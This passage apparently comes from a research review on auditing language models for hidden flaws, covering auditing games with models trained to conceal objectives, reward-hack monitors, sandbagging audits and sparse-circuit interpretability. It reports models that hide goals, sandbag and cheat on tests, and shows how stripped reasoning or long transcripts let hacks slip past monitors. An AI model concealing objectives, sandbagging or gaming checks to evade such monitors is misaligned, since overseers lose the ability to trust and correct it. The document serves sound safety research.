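A large language model has billions of weights and no short list of rules, so little about it can be counted except its size. The strongest evidence suggests that an audit's success depends on how the flaw got into the model, which tools and information the auditor has, and how capable the auditor is, none of which is a form of simplicity. Weaker evidence suggests that flaws are harder to find in long records of a model's behaviour, and in one case a small circuit helped researchers find a flaw.

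### Fifty-six models of the same size

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit 52 biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The game took tens of researcher-hours, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

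A game with one model shows that such an audit can succeed, but not what decides whether it does. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and made many more models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four models to show each one. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of further training that made it less likely to confess to the behaviour.

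The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

The auditor's success rate varied greatly with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B with the same architecture, so a proxy based on size would give them all the same score and couldn't predict any of this difference.

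The behaviours also differed in how often they appeared. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, and the auditor reliably found it just by chatting. Another behaviour, giving only positive feedback, appears only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. The auditor rarely found it by chatting because, as with the decision tree's backdoor, the trigger was rare. One tool had the model write the user's messages as well as its own. In those messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic, and this clue raised the auditor's success to 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

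### When a good tool doesn't help

This table shows how often the auditor succeeded when it had one extra tool besides ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
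| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the same techniques gave no benefit, partly because the auditor seldom used them. For example, the auditor never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

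Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence when they test it alone but fail to help an auditor. Some tools distracted the auditor. With Petri's summaries, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but its successes with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. In other audits, the auditor had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. In a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions. The data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 similarly failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

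Training also affected whether tools helped. On the easiest group, tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better. These success rates come from a lenient test, since the auditor had ten guesses and there were no clean models on which to measure false alarms.

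An auditor who has the model from before the flaw was planted can look for what changed. For each possible next token *v* after a text *x*, Kocher and colleagues calculate

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score from the new model − score from the original model.

One auditing method collects the tokens whose scores rise most often across ordinary web text. A model trained on documents about baking might give "cake" a higher score even when the text has nothing to do with food. Researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data to make the topic harder to detect. At every mixing ratio they tested, an AI auditor identified the topic better with these tokens than with the output of an earlier method. On a model with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

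If any kind of simplicity matters in these audits, it may be the simplicity of the change that training makes to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit because narrow training alters only a small, interpretable part of what a model represents.

### Changing what the auditor reads

In most recent work on detecting reward hacks, an AI monitor reads a transcript of an agent's actions. Transcript length is weak evidence of how simple the agent's policy is, since a simple policy can run for hours. But in these studies, researchers can change what the monitor reads without changing the hack.

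*Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could detect agents that cheated on tasks in a computer terminal. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each transcript looked, once with the agent's written reasoning and once with only its actions and their results. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest transcripts, it caught 82% of the cheating transcripts with the reasoning and 44% without it. Removing the reasoning made the transcripts shorter and left in everything the agent did, but it made the cheating harder to detect.

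Comparison helps too. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 transcripts of coding work, 249 of them clean. They showed these to language models either alone or in groups of up to ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. The paper calls this a detection rate, but it is an average of F1 scores, and each F1 score combines precision (the share of reports that are right) with recall (the share of cases found):

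F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it reviewed them in groups of ten. Seeing clean transcripts next to hacked ones probably gave the models a better idea of what normal work looks like.

Background information can also change the outcome of an audit, though not always for the better. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents a situation and other models rate how badly the target behaves, from 1 to 10. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four auditor-target pairs. Giving the auditor a real codebase cut the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two pairs, scores were already near the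 minimum.

Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor instead got only the abstract of the paper that introduced the test the transcripts came from. The abstract may have hinted at how to provoke reward hacking. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested. The researchers planted no flaw in this study, so a higher score means that the auditor provoked more bad behaviour, not that it detected more.

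### A better monitor or a two-rule script

Some monitors perform much better than others on the same transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) presents HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts in which AI agents cheat at machine-learning research. Eight language models had to name the exact commands that made up each hack. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 score, at 65%, and GLM-5.2 had the lowest, at 32%.

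*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell a hack from an honest mistake. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could raise its score unfairly by removing orders from its list or marking unfinished ones as complete. Honest mistakes can also give an agent a higher score than it deserves. This table covers 14 episodes with attempted hacks and 35 honest failures.

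| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms on honest failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Script with two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small model's prompt mainly changed how readily it raised an alarm, while Gemini was better at telling the two apart. The size of Gemini's advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 hacks. The script did best because its rules describe exactly these two hacks. Liu and Yang's script similarly looked for three known kinds of flaw.

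Kezendirane also tried a hack that neither the script nor the prompts mention, in which the agent completes orders that aren't part of its task. Gemini flagged none of 30 such episodes, although it usually described correctly what the agent had done. The small model, run on 25 of them, flagged every one and raised no false alarms on 25 similar honest episodes, but its explanations described things that had never happened. Both models therefore failed if an auditor has to identify the flaw as well as raise an alarm.

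More evidence didn't always help either. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, Gemini caught two fewer of the original 14 hacks with one prompt and four fewer with the other.

### Subtle hacks and long transcripts

Some kinds of hack are easier to detect than others. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined existing datasets and compared several monitors. The four stronger monitors correctly classified 98% to 100% of examples in which the hack tampered with the code that computes the reward. They correctly classified 54% to 72% of examples in which the hack interfered with the test environment, such as by changing a time limit, but there were at most 43 of these examples.

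Deshpande and colleagues found that models were much better at naming hacks that change code or tests in recognisable ways than hacks that depend on the purpose of the work. Some models noticed questionable behaviour but dismissed it because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. In *Terminal Wrench*, removing mentions of cheating from the agent's reasoning was most effective at hiding hacks that looked like legitimate work. All these comparisons are between different hacks, so something other than subtlety could explain part of the pattern.

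Hacks are probably harder to find in long transcripts. Half of the transcripts in HackBench have more than a million characters, and the median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the other commands would raise two or three false alarms in the median transcript. But Li and colleagues report no comparison with short transcripts, so HackBench doesn't show how much length matters. It also has no clean transcripts.

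Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sets of transcripts with many steps and tools than on the other data. The share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These transcripts also differed in task, format and mix of hacks, so the researchers don't attribute the drop to length.

The most direct evidence on length comes from Martin and Roger (2026). According to Kezendirane, they found that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in a short transcript. Because the extra activity was harmless, this is close to the test that the research on C programs lacked. It suggests that flaws are harder to find when there is more to read, but the monitors were reading a record of the policy's actions, not the policy itself.

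### Five suspects and a layer that does nothing

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave three or four auditors five language models. Two were built to mislead the auditors by sandbagging, which means doing worse on tests than they could. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to query the models and look inside them, then another 80 in which they could also train them. This table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

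| Model | Sandbagged? | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing by coin toss would average two and a half. Without the three honest models, the first phase would have looked much better, with one of the two sandbagging models caught and no false alarms.

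Training helped the auditors find Cedar, whose performance jumped after training on a single correct answer. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so this method can cause false alarms. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew, or train Oak on the task where it sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that this training would probably have corrected both mistakes.

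In an earlier practice game, the auditors spent only 40 person-hours and missed only one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues call these models simple, meaning that their makers had hardly tried to fool anyone rather than that they were small. This suggests that deliberate concealment matters a great deal. Still, Taylor and colleagues can't estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of auditors.

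Yew comes closest to a test of size. It was a copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. These made it look larger without changing its effective complexity. The auditors could compare Yew with the original model, which they knew was honest, yet they were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. They may have expected better results from a model that size, although Taylor and colleagues don't report that this was the reason. If it was, a size score misled the auditors about what the model should be able to do.

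### Reading a circuit that counts brackets

Researchers can also train a language model so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed parts of the model until only those needed for good performance remained. They called the remaining parts a circuit and measured its size by counting its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

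One of these circuits led the researchers to a flaw. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket if it was flat or two if it was nested. The circuit doesn't count the open brackets. It averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough:

average = open brackets / tokens so far.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15, a number invented for this example. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. After 20 tokens the average falls to 0.1, and the model treats the list as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite mistake by raising the average for a flat list.

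Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and confirmed them in the model. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so studying a small circuit in one model helped reveal a flaw that other models shared.

This is evidence that a small circuit can help someone find a flaw, but it doesn't show that a smaller circuit helps more than a larger one. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each. They didn't give anyone a larger circuit with the same flaw. They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

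A small circuit could also leave out the flaw an auditor is looking for. The method keeps only what the model needs for the chosen examples, so it would probably drop a backdoor that those examples don't trigger, just as a size penalty removed the backdoor from a copied decision tree. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, while the researchers' simplified diagram has only four.

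A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that these circuits don't match the models' true computations. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains weights one at a time instead of relying on a circuit. It found plausible explanations for many of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in an ordinary model. It tested how well each explanation fits its weight, not whether the explanation would help an auditor notice a flaw.

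Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to build leading models that are sparse. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate part of an ordinary one, but an auditor would then have to check that the copy had the same flaw.
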